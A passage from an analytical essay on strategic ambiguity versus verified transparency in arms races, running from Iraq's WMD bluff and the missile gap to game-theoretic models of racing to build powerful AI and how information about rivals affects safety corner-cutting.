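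The fullest account of Saddam's reasons is *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the 2004 report of the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team under Charles Duelfer that searched for the weapons after the invasion. It concluded that Iraq's capability had essentially been gone since 1991. Saddam had to show that he had disarmed to get the United Nations to lift its sanctions, but he also wanted Iran to think that he might still have the weapons. He never resolved the contradiction.

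Senior Iraqi officials considered Iran, which had fought Iraq from 1980 to 1988, their main enemy in the region. Saddam thought that the UN's inconclusive findings made the Iranians hesitate. He compared inspections to a blow on the wrist, which can disable a strong arm. In June 2004, as a prisoner, he told an FBI agent that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how Washington would react to his refusing inspectors, according to The Irish Times' *Saddam saw Iran as main enemy, records suggest*. The Mail & Guardian reported from the same files that he also thought the inspectors would have shown the Iranians where to do the most damage.

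Saddam badly misjudged the United States. He believed that his chemical and biological weapons had stopped American-led forces from going further after they liberated Kuwait in 1991. By late 2002 he had convinced himself that the Americans would not invade, because they feared casualties and already had the military presence they wanted in the Gulf. If they attacked at all, he expected something like the four-day bombing campaign of December 1998.

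The bluff may have been less of a strategy than it looks in hindsight. Saddam's cousin Ali Hasan al-Majid told interrogators that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy. The survey group warned that its prisoners feared prosecution, and Saddam had reason to present years of obstruction as shrewd statecraft. Some of the obstruction had other motives, though to outsiders it looked much like hiding weapons. In July 1998, Iraqi officials seized a document about the air force's use of chemical weapons from an inspector, and Iraqi leaders worried that Iran could use such evidence to claim reparations. Later that year, according to a former official, Saddam kept inspectors out of a party headquarters because he thought they could reveal his location to American bombers.

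Saddam also had little to gain from honesty. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that revealing more about past weapons made the UN unlikely to lift sanctions, while continued denial also kept them in place. Saddam told his ministers they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

### Why denials and inspections did not prevent the invasion

By 2002 Iraq could no longer easily prove that it had disarmed. In 1995, after a senior official defected, the government admitted it had hidden Scud-type missiles from inspectors but said it had destroyed them by late 1991. According to the key findings published with *Regime Strategic Intent*, the UN could not verify this and became warier of whatever Iraq admitted. The survey group later found no evidence that Iraq had kept any of the missiles. *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (Battle, 2009) notes Saddam's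 acknowledgment in his FBI interviews that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake.

The doubt reached Saddam's own government. In a June 1995 meeting, he said that Iraq had no biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, according to the Wilson Center's record, *Saddam Hussein Meeting with Ba'ath Party Members* (1995). Yet many of his generals were surprised when he told them this in December 2002, and morale dropped. His minister of military industry, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something, because he could not see why else President Bush would be so sure that Iraq had weapons.

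Inspectors returned in November 2002, and Saddam ordered his officials to cooperate completely. By the time the inspectors left on March 18, 2003, they had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites without finding an arsenal. Iraq had also started destroying a type of missile on their orders. But its security services still watched the inspectors closely, and its army was moving equipment to protect it from air raids. Western intelligence agencies had trouble telling these precautions from efforts to hide weapons. The invasion began two days after the inspectors left.

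Whether better proof could have prevented the Iraq War depends on why the United States invaded, which historians dispute. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into a security school, which stresses fear of Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which thinks the main purpose was to preserve and extend American dominance. An essay on the political science blog Duck of Minerva makes a version of the security argument, in which suspected work on nuclear weapons was the main reason for the invasion. Convincing proof might have prevented the war if the security school is right, but not if the hegemony school is, because the Bush administration would then have been a hawk in the game's sense and inspectors could not have changed its mind.

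The security school's account fits poorly with the theory of deterrence by doubt. In the theory, an opportunist holds back because B may be armed, but in this account the Americans attacked because they thought Iraq was armed or soon would be. Baliga and Sjöström mention such a leader as a possible extension of their game: a "tough dove", who has no wish to attack an unarmed country but will attack an armed one if there is enough risk that its leader is crazy. The attacks of September 11, 2001 presumably raised Washington's estimate of that risk, and Saddam made things worse by refusing, against his cabinet's advice, to offer official condolences.

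Iraq went without weapons of mass destruction for more than a decade, which fits the theory, but sanctions explain this more simply, since Saddam wanted them lifted before he rebuilt anything. It is also unclear whether doubt restrained Iran. Iran did not invade, but Iraqi officials thought its forces were not ready to. In April 2001 Iran fired more than 60 missiles at an Iranian opposition group's base in Iraq, so whatever doubt it felt did not prevent a limited attack.

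### Two audiences

Saddam's underlying problem was that one rival might attack Iraq for being weak and another for being strong. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) models this situation and finds that ambiguity can be an equilibrium, depending on how hawkish the two adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

The range of doubt that keeps a country safe can be narrow, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Iran would exploit Iraq's weakness unless it thought there was at least a 20 percent chance that Iraq had chemical weapons, and the United States would attack if it put the chance above 50 percent. Iraq is safe if both countries' estimates fall between 20 and 50 percent. If a terrorist attack then lowers the American limit to 10 percent, no shared estimate can deter Iran without provoking an American attack. Iraq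 would have to convince the United States that it was unarmed without letting Iran find out. That was hardly possible with UN inspectors, because they reported to the Security Council.

Iraq could do little about either limit, and the American one could fall within days. Saddam had built up a reputation for hiding weapons over a decade and could not undo it in days.

### Iran just short of a weapon

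Iran's nuclear programme before June 2025 created a different sort of doubt. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, still visited the enrichment plants and measured the uranium. By mid-June they estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. Enriching uranium to that level takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, which is about 90 percent. With further enrichment, the stockpile could have supplied roughly ten bombs.

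The inspectors saw much less of the rest of the programme. Iran had cut back their access in February 2021, and they had since lost track of how many uranium-enriching centrifuges it was making. They could not find out whether Iran's leaders would decide to build a bomb. American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building one, but Israel attacked on June 13, and American forces struck three nuclear sites nine days later.

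If Iran's aim was to deter an attack, its posture left the wrong things uncertain. Its enemies knew it had enough uranium to worry about, and they could be fairly confident it had no finished bomb to retaliate with. Baliga and Sjöström left this situation to future work, but noted that a state that has completed only some of the steps towards a weapon may be vulnerable to a preemptive attack, and that such an attack becomes less likely once it has completed them all.

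After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. Doubt was now much greater than before, but it did not protect Iran from further American and Israeli attacks in 2026. The attackers also had other aims by then, so the 2026 attacks are weaker evidence about the effect of doubt.

Iran's threshold posture arguably served it well for years as a bargaining chip, because the nuclear programme gave Iran something to trade for sanctions relief in the 2015 deal. The posture may also have helped deter open attack. Iran's enemies sabotaged facilities and killed scientists, but they did not openly bomb its main enrichment plants until 2025, when they decided that they could accept the consequences.

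### What a mistaken attack costs

Doubt deters an opportunist only if he would lose heavily by attacking an armed country by mistake. In the earlier illustration, he would lose 8 points, and a 20 percent chance of weapons was enough to make him hesitate. If he would lose only 2 points, he would attack unless the chance was at least 50 percent. B would then have to pay for its programme every time to create enough doubt, so it would save nothing compared with having visible weapons.

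In 2003 American commanders expected to defeat Iraq even if it used chemical weapons. The Iraqi defence minister thought that if his army had fought better, the invaders would have suffered more casualties but still won. A suspected nuclear bomb would have been a much stronger deterrent, but convincing anyone that one exists is harder, because the factories needed to build it are large and outsiders know what to look for.

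### Hinting at a hidden AI model

A government whose laboratories lag behind could hint that it has an unreleased model far better than anything its companies sell. China could do this with some credibility, since outsiders cannot see all of its compute and the leading American laboratories are known to have stronger models than they release. A country with no large data centres would be less credible. Even China could not rely on hints alone forever. In the game, rivals take the possibility of weapons seriously because B sometimes builds them.

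A hidden model would also need to make some hostile act riskier. It might do so if the United States were considering a cyberattack on China and feared that the model could block the attack or help China retaliate. But American officials also worry about losing their lead, and their natural response to a possible hidden model is to speed up their own laboratories, which would intensify the competition that the hint was supposed to replace.

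The lagging government would save the cost of chips, electricity and researchers by not building the AI model, which would be a real saving if the model were useful only for deterrence. In Baliga and Sjöström's analysis, weapons are valuable mainly for self-defence, and they acknowledge that strategic ambiguity breaks down if benefits that require publicity, such as prestige, matter too much. A frontier AI model also earns money. Suppose that in the earlier illustration a successful programme also brought B 3 points in sales. With an even chance of success, the expected sales are worth 1.5 points, three times the cost of the programme, so B would build with or without inspectors.

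A specialised military system, such as one for breaking into a rival's power grid, is closer to the weapons in the game. It has no customers, and its owner has reason to hide it because a rival that knew about it could patch the flaws it exploits. But a state that already has a capable general model might be able to adapt that model for the job cheaply, and in the game B builds cheap weapons whether or not it can hide them. Doubt could replace building only for a system that is expensive and has little commercial use, and few AI systems seem to fit that description.

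A hint from Beijing meant to make American commanders cautious would also reach the officials who decide which chips China may buy, and they might tighten the rules. If the hint frightened Washington into planning sabotage, Beijing would have trouble taking it back. Iraq failed to prove that it had got rid of its missiles, which are large and need factories and launchers. China would probably find it even harder to prove that it didn't have an AI model, because a model's weights fit on a few hard drives.

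## Worst-case assumptions and the security dilemma

If China could not prove that it had no hidden AI model, American officials would have to choose between planning for the model they thought most likely and planning for the strongest one that the evidence did not rule out. Planning for the strongest is a worst-case assumption, and supporters of verified transparency think such assumptions are the main way ignorance speeds up an arms race.

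### Why peaceful states arm

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from the fact that no higher authority can enforce promises between states. Each state therefore has to protect itself, and many ways of doing so make other states less safe. Bars on a householder's windows don't threaten the neighbours, but the large navy Britain built to protect its shipping could also raid any rival's coast and cut off its trade, whatever the British intended.

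Jervis compares states to the hunters in a story by Rousseau. If all stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one runs after a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who suspects that another will leave has reason to leave first. For states, catching the stag corresponds to mutual restraint, and the worst outcome is to be unarmed while others are armed.

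Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 that compared the results of building railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both countries built, they would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memorandum favoured building and never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the "spiral model", in which states that want only security still end up competing. A state's arms build-up can hurt it by leaving its rival less able to defend itself and by convincing the rival that the state is aggressive. Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), adds a way out, in which a peaceful state shows its intentions through a gesture that would be too great a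 sacrifice for an aggressive one. Mikhail Gorbachev did this in 1988 when he announced large withdrawals of Soviet troops and tanks from Eastern Europe.

The argument for transparency builds on this work:

1. A state cannot read its rivals' intentions, and a friendly government may not last.
2. The state therefore arms against whatever it cannot rule out.
3. Its rivals see the new arms, cannot read its intentions either, and arm in turn.
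4. Reliable facts would reduce what each side has to guard against, so both would arm less.

Jervis accepts the conclusion about reliable facts only if each side is willing to cooperate when it expects the other to. Inspections can relieve immediate fears and warn of new dangers, so a state can wait before it arms, but even perfect inspections can't show what a rival will want in five years.

How long a state can wait before arming depends on what it would lose if its rival cheated. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country could survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain. People who held the second view would want to arm unless the evidence of Soviet restraint was extremely good.

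### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. American intelligence agencies had few sources inside the country and could not tell how many missiles would follow. *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958* warned of a "gap" in which American missiles would lag dangerously behind, with the worst years from 1960 to 1964.

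The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear in February 1959 by announcing, as a bluff, that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. CIA papers that year presented the claim as fact, according to an internal history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study of the episode.

By 1960, Army and Navy intelligence expected about 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Air Force expected about 200 and the CIA's estimate fell in between. The agencies had little evidence besides a few test flights and rough guesses about factory capacity. Their differences mattered for planning because, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, the largest of three possible Soviet programmes would let Soviet planners count on severely damaging most American bomber bases in an opening salvo by about mid-1961.

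Bird and Bird also point out that the biggest exaggerations came from the Air Force, the service that stood to gain most from a large threat. Some of what looked like prudent worst-case planning was probably an argument for a bigger budget.

Better evidence came from the Corona satellites. The first fully successful one, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. Analysts needed this breadth to show that missiles were absent, which a few pictures of empty forest could not do. By the summer of 1961 they could see that many of the places they had suspected were not missile sites. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

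In September 1961 the agencies made what they called a "sharp downward revision". The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Even this was probably too high, because the Soviets had deployed their first ICBM at only one operational site, where historians usually count four launchers.

| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBMs or launchers, 1961 |
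|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, 1960 | about 200 |
| Army and Navy forecast, 1960 | about 50 |
| Air Force view, September 1961 | about 50 |
| Majority estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Usual later count | 4 |

Despite the new evidence, the head of Air Force intelligence dissented from the September estimate. He expected about 250 launchers by mid-1963, while the majority expected 75 to 125. The evidence left some room for disagreement, because the agencies claimed good coverage of only a little over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be.

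The missile gap is strong evidence that ignorance raises estimates of a rival's strength and that reliable facts can lower them. Corona satellites gathered those facts by spying, however, so the episode does not show whether the Soviet Union would have agreed to inspections. It also does not show whether lower estimates led to fewer weapons.

### The American build-up after the gap closed

Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense under Kennedy, told the broadcaster WGBH that he and his colleagues had concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favour. They kept building missiles anyway. According to *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* (Bernstein, 2012), the United States had about 177 ICBMs by October 1962 and the Soviet Union had 20 to 44. By 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs and another 656 missiles on submarines.

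Most of the ICBMs were Minutemen. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), Gilpatric recalled that the Air Force first wanted several thousand of them, came down to 2,000, and was bitterly disappointed when the administration settled on 1,000. He attributed this partly to rivalry with the Navy, which had got ahead with its Polaris submarines.

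Critics of the argument for transparency can cite this as a programme that continued through momentum after its original justification had gone. It is hard to see why a country would need 1,000 new missiles to match 25 launchers. But the lower estimates may have helped the administration refuse the other 1,000.

American planners also had future Soviet forces in mind, since missiles take years to build. The September 1961 estimate assumed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred. The Soviet force grew quickly. A later estimate published by the Office of the Historian put it at 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964, and one posted by The Black Vault put it at 1,527 by October 1972. The Americans were right to expect growth, but some of it was probably a response to their own build-up. They could not learn from an accurate count in 1961 how many missiles the Soviets would have built if the United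 States had stopped.

Timing may explain part of the result. The shock of 1957 led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes, and by 1961 these had contractors, bases and supporters in Congress. Good photographs in 1958 might have prevented some of the spending on these programmes. That possibility is the best reply to the objection about momentum, though nobody can test it.

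### Gilpatric's speech and the missiles in Cuba

The administration decided to make its discovery public. On October 21, 1961, Gilpatric told a meeting of business leaders in Virginia that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviets could deliver by striking first. In the same speech, excerpted in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he announced that the government was speeding up deliveries of Polaris submarines and had enlarged the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles.

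Kennedy had read the text beforehand. Gilpatric later explained that it was meant to discourage Soviet moves against Berlin and to win over NATO allies to a new defence policy. According to a letter in the collections of the National Library of Medicine, American officials also briefed NATO governments in detail, knowing that Soviet agents had penetrated some of them.

Soviet leaders knew how few ICBMs they had, and now they learned that Washington knew it too, so Khrushchev could no longer rely on bluffing. He had plenty of shorter-range missiles, with an estimated 250 to 300 launchers, but these could not reach the United States from Soviet territory. In 1962 he secretly sent some to Cuba, within range of the United States.

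Historians disagree about how closely the two events are connected. Bernstein lists three motives that scholars now generally accept: narrowing the missile gap, defending Cuba from an American attack, and responding to American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the missile imbalance the most serious of Khrushchev's worries when he thought of the plan in May 1962.

*MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018) traces how explanations of the Cuban missile deployment have changed. Before Soviet records became available, scholars tended to see it as a calculated remedy for Soviet weakness. Later work, much of it by Russian historians, emphasised Khrushchev's wish to save Fidel Castro's revolution. Craig and Radchenko stress prestige, since Khrushchev resented that the Americans had bases next to his country and would not let him have one next to theirs. They also note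 that he raised the subject of missiles in Cuba in a letter to Kennedy in April 1961, six months before Gilpatric spoke.

Gilpatric's speech was therefore not the origin of the idea, though it may have made the plan more attractive by ruling out the easier option of bluffing. But the Soviet Union would have been just as far behind if Gilpatric had stayed silent, and the threat to Cuba was real. *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (Schwarz, 2013) reviews the work of the historian Sheldon Stern, who holds the Kennedy administration substantially responsible for the crisis. The administration was running a secret campaign of sabotage and assassination plots to overthrow the Cuban government.

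Ignorance also contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* blames the myth of the missile gap for raising tensions and helping bring American missiles to Europe. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey then became one of Khrushchev's grievances. He had also followed the American debate about the gap with alarm, though his own boasts had helped start it. He knew the claims of Soviet superiority were false, and because he believed that journalists wrote what their government thought, he suspected a sinister purpose behind them.

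A state that is behind has good reason to fear proof of its rival's lead. The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a July 1961 meeting at which military and intelligence leaders briefed Kennedy on plans for a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Some of these leaders apparently believed that the United States might be far enough ahead in late 1963 for such a strike to succeed. A Soviet planner who made the worst-case assumption about them would have been close to the truth.

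Supporters of transparency can reply that the leading country should combine disclosure with reassurance. Jervis mentions American analysts who argued around 1960 that both countries would be safer if the Soviets put their missiles in hardened sites, because a state that can survive a first strike has less reason to panic. Gilpatric offered no such reassurance when he disclosed the American lead, and he added that the lead would grow.

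Disclosure may be safer when neither side is far ahead, although in some race models learning of near-parity raises the risk. In 1972, when each side had more than 1,000 ICBM launchers, Washington and Moscow agreed to freeze the number and not to interfere with the satellites used to verify the freeze. The agreement is probably the best Cold War evidence that verifiable facts can support restraint. Both sides then put more warheads on each missile, which the agreement allowed.

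### The German bomb

Fear of a rival's secret programme also started the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. German chemists had split the uranium atom in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that such research could lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Many of the project's scientists were refugees from Hitler who were terrified that he would get the bomb first.

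German authorities decided in 1942 not to attempt an atomic bomb on an industrial scale. The Allies did not know this, and the Manhattan Project grew to more than 100,000 workers and cost about $2 billion.

Alsos, an American intelligence mission, followed the Allied armies through Europe to find out how far Germany had got towards an atomic bomb. In Strasbourg in late November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, which showed that German work was still at the laboratory stage and far from producing a bomb. Goudsmit later recalled telling an officer how wonderful it was that the United States would not need to use its own bomb, and the officer replying that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it.

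Work on the American bomb continued at full speed. The United States tested one in July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because he had learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He is usually described as the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience.

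By then Germany was no longer the only reason for building the bomb. A committee overseeing the project had discussed a Japanese target as early as May 1943. Officials had also spent a large sum that they would one day have to justify to Congress. Some were already thinking about the Soviet Union, which was replacing Germany as the rival that made the work urgent. Alsos later collected German uranium and scientists, partly to keep them from the Soviets.

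The German case supports the argument for transparency less well than the missile gap does. The Allies' fear was sincere and the new evidence was convincing, but the evidence seems to have made almost no difference to the project. However, it arrived during a world war, about two and a half years after the decision to build the bomb, and secrecy kept it from most of the people doing the work. If the Allies had known in 1942 how little Germany was doing, they might have given the bomb a lower priority.

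### Rivals who want more than security

Jervis gives an example that complicates his own theory. Many British leaders of the 1930s blamed the First World War partly on misunderstandings between states, so they were inclined to see Hitler's grievances as limited and legitimate, and they tried to reassure him. Reassurance would have suited an insecure Germany, but it was disastrous with one that wanted to dominate Europe.

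Accurate counts of German aircraft would have been useful even though they would not have settled what Hitler wanted, because a country facing an aggressor needs to know how much to arm and against what. Kydd's work also suggests that if peaceful states are willing to accept inspections or make substantial concessions, a refusal is some evidence of bad intentions. The evidence is weak, though, because a peaceful state may refuse in order to protect its secrets.

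Facts about a real build-up will usually make the other side arm more. Governments often assume something milder than the worst case the evidence allows, as Britain did in the 1930s, and then the truth can come as a shock. Better evidence could be relied on to calm them only if they always planned for that worst case. Transparency lowers arming when the rival is weaker than people fear, as the Soviet Union was in 1961, and raises it when the rival is stronger.

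### The trap in racing to superintelligence

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply the security dilemma to artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some Americans want a national project to build it before China does. Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind this proposal but argue that they count against it.

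The proposal assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons. It also assumes that governments understand this and care above all about survival. But under these assumptions, China would have strong reasons to attack an American project before it finished. An AI able to defeat great powers' armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end democracy at home.

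Katzke and Futerman argue that, given these dangers, each country would prefer that nobody build superintelligence and would race only if it expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as Jervis's stag hunt. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

They give an example in which each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets nothing. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* points on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. With these payoffs, even poor verification could be enough to make holding back the better choice.

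The result is sensitive to the numbers, however, and changing one of them at a time gives very different answers:

| Payoffs | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| As in *The Manhattan Trap* | 11% |
| Mutual restraint worth 3 instead of 10 | 50% |
| Being left behind worth −20 instead of 0 | 72% |
| Racing alone worth 12 instead of 2 | no level is enough |

Being left behind is the most troubling case. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, the country without it is at its rival's mercy, and scoring that outcome only one point below a mutual race seems too mild. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb reasoned in much the same way. Verification could still work, but it would have to be good.

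Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how better information could change a government's decision. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it, and that if it does not build, there is a 20 percent chance that China will. It considers that outcome as bad as losing control, so it builds. If inspections lowered the second estimate to 5 percent, the United States would hold back, even if it feared both outcomes as much as before.

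The argument depends heavily on the claim that winning the race is worth little even to the winner. A government that trusted its engineers to keep control, or that wanted dominance, would prefer racing alone to any other outcome. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and inspectors could report cheating but could not remove the incentive to cheat. The government's confidence might be misplaced, but its choice depends on what it believes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he does not consider victory a trap.

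The decisive advantage also has to arrive suddenly. If AI improved military power gradually, rivals could keep up and nobody would gain complete dominance. That would greatly weaken the case for a crash programme and the argument that one would provoke a war.

Katzke and Futerman also assume that outsiders could spot a superintelligence project and distinguish it from civilian AI. They expect such a project to need enormous data centres that satellites can see, but acknowledge that spreading the training over many sites, or finding much more efficient methods, would make control harder. Distinguishing the project from civilian AI already looks doubtful, because the same data centres train new models and serve customers. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell the difference might also learn secrets that the inspected country wanted to protect.

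Analysts settled the dispute over the missile gap by counting launchers. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting" and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead.

Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A US congressional commission nonetheless recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024. If their judgement is right, convincing evidence of Chinese restraint would undercut the main argument for such a programme, and would be more useful before the programme started. In the Second World War, the Alsos mission found evidence at Strasbourg that Germany was not close to a bomb, but by then the American bomb was less than a year from completion.

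## What race models say about knowing a rival's progress

Accurate news about a rival is calming when the rival is further behind than people feared, as Germany was in 1944, but it can be alarming when the rival is almost level. Researchers have used several mathematical models of technology races to study which effect matters more. Most of these models measure danger by how much competitors cut back on safety to win.

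### A race without luck

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random from a range between 0 and µ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is subtracted from its capability because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest remainder wins and switches on its AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

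A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams if another team's AI works. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. They conclude that danger rises the more the teams know. Their formulas give a more mixed picture, as these results for two teams show:

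| Enmity | Range of capability | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes care if it is strong, because it will probably win anyway, and cuts corners if it is weak. A reckless team therefore wins only if both teams are weak. If each team knows the other's capability, two strong teams will also cut corners when they are close. Close races are much more common than races between two weak teams. There is a 19 percent chance that the teams' capabilities differ by less than a tenth of the range, but only a 1 percent chance that both fall in the bottom tenth.

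In the last row of the table, the range of capabilities is so narrow that every team is weak and cuts corners when it knows only its own. Learning the other team's capability then helps, because some pairs of teams discover a gap wide enough to make cutting corners pointless. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception, though not in their abstract.

In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities. "Racing to the Precipice" (2013) suggests that this was close to the real situation in AI, because researchers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work. It fits 2026 much less well, since laboratories can now compare themselves with their competitors on dozens of tests.

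### Adding luck

In this first model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop this assumption. Their competitors are two states building a dangerous military technology. State *i* has capability x_i and chooses safety s_i, which leaves it with performance k_i = x_i − s_i. Its chance of beating state *j* is

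Pr(i wins) = e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

The decisiveness of the race, *m*, is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 wins 60 percent of the time when *m* is 4, 69 percent when it is 8 and over 99 percent when it is 50. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

State *i* tries to make this payoff as large as possible:

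s_i·Pr(i wins) + (1 − η)·s_j·Pr(j wins)

The first part is the chance that state *i* wins and its technology works. The second is the chance that its rival wins safely, multiplied by what that outcome is worth to state *i*. As before, η is enmity.

Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the model for the same three situations: no information, private information and public information. Private information is the closest to strategic ambiguity, since each state knows its own capability but can only guess its rival's. They find that private information is never safer than no information. Whether public information is safer than private information depends on decisiveness. In the example they plot, with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information is safer up to a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it.

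Under public information, most of the danger comes from states that discover they are close. As decisiveness falls and luck plays a larger part, cutting corners does little to improve even these states' chances of winning, so they quickly become more careful. Weak states cause much of the danger under private information, because they cut corners in the hope of overtaking a rival whose progress they can't see. They respond less to a fall in decisiveness, so the private case becomes riskier than the public one.

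The advantage of private information may also shrink when decisiveness is extremely high. For the same enmity and range of capability, the formulas for infinite decisiveness give a disaster risk of just under 50 percent in both cases.

### Level rivals and distant ones

A worked example shows what a state does when it learns its rival's capability. If a state lowers its safety slightly, it becomes more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. At its best choice the two effects cancel out, which happens when

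s_i = 1/(m·Pr(j wins)) + (1 − η)·s_j

or when safety reaches its maximum of 1. The numbers below come from solving this equation for both states at once and do not appear in the paper.

If decisiveness is 8, enmity is 0.5 and the states know that they are level, each has an even chance of winning, and the equation becomes s = 0.25 + 0.5s. Both then choose a safety of 0.5, so the race has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster.

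Suppose that one state is ahead by 0.5 and both know it. The leader can be careful and chooses a level of care of about 0.96, while the laggard chooses about 0.63. The leader wins about 80 percent of the time, and the chance of disaster falls to about 11 percent.

The table gives the chance of disaster for other known gaps and other levels of decisiveness, with enmity still at 0.5:

| Known gap | Decisiveness 4 | Decisiveness 8 | Decisiveness 16 |
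|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 4% | 39% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 11% | 17% |

In the more decisive races, danger is greatest when rivals are level, and a wide gap reduces it greatly. At a decisiveness of 4, however, a gap slightly increases the danger. Level rivals take every precaution in that race, but a rival that is 0.5 behind lowers its safety to 0.82. It will probably lose anyway, so it gives up little by making its unlikely victory more dangerous.

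A government deciding whether to open its laboratories may not know which gap it would reveal, so it needs to compare averages. Suppose that each state is equally likely to be strong, with a capability of 0.5, or weak, with a capability of 0. Half the time they are level, and half the time one is 0.5 ahead. The average chance of disaster is then:

| Decisiveness | Each state knows only its own capability | Each state knows both |
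|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5% | 2% |
| 8 | 29% | 30% |
| 16 | 50% | 46% |

Openness is slightly better in the first row, slightly worse in the second and better in the third. The third result does not fit the rule that public knowledge is more dangerous in highly decisive races, because that rule also depends on how widely capabilities vary. With only two possible capability levels, whether a state reveals its capability changes the risk by a few percentage points at most, while decisiveness changes it by tens of points. When capabilities vary more, information can have a much larger effect. It nearly triples the risk in the first row of the table for Armstrong and colleagues' model.

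The states would be much safer if neither knew even its own strength. At a decisiveness of 8, both would choose a safety of about 0.93, and the chance of disaster would be about 7 percent. Cutting corners helps most when the race is close, and neither state could tell whether it was. But a government can hardly avoid knowing what its own laboratories have built.

### Doubt about the rival and doubt about the technology

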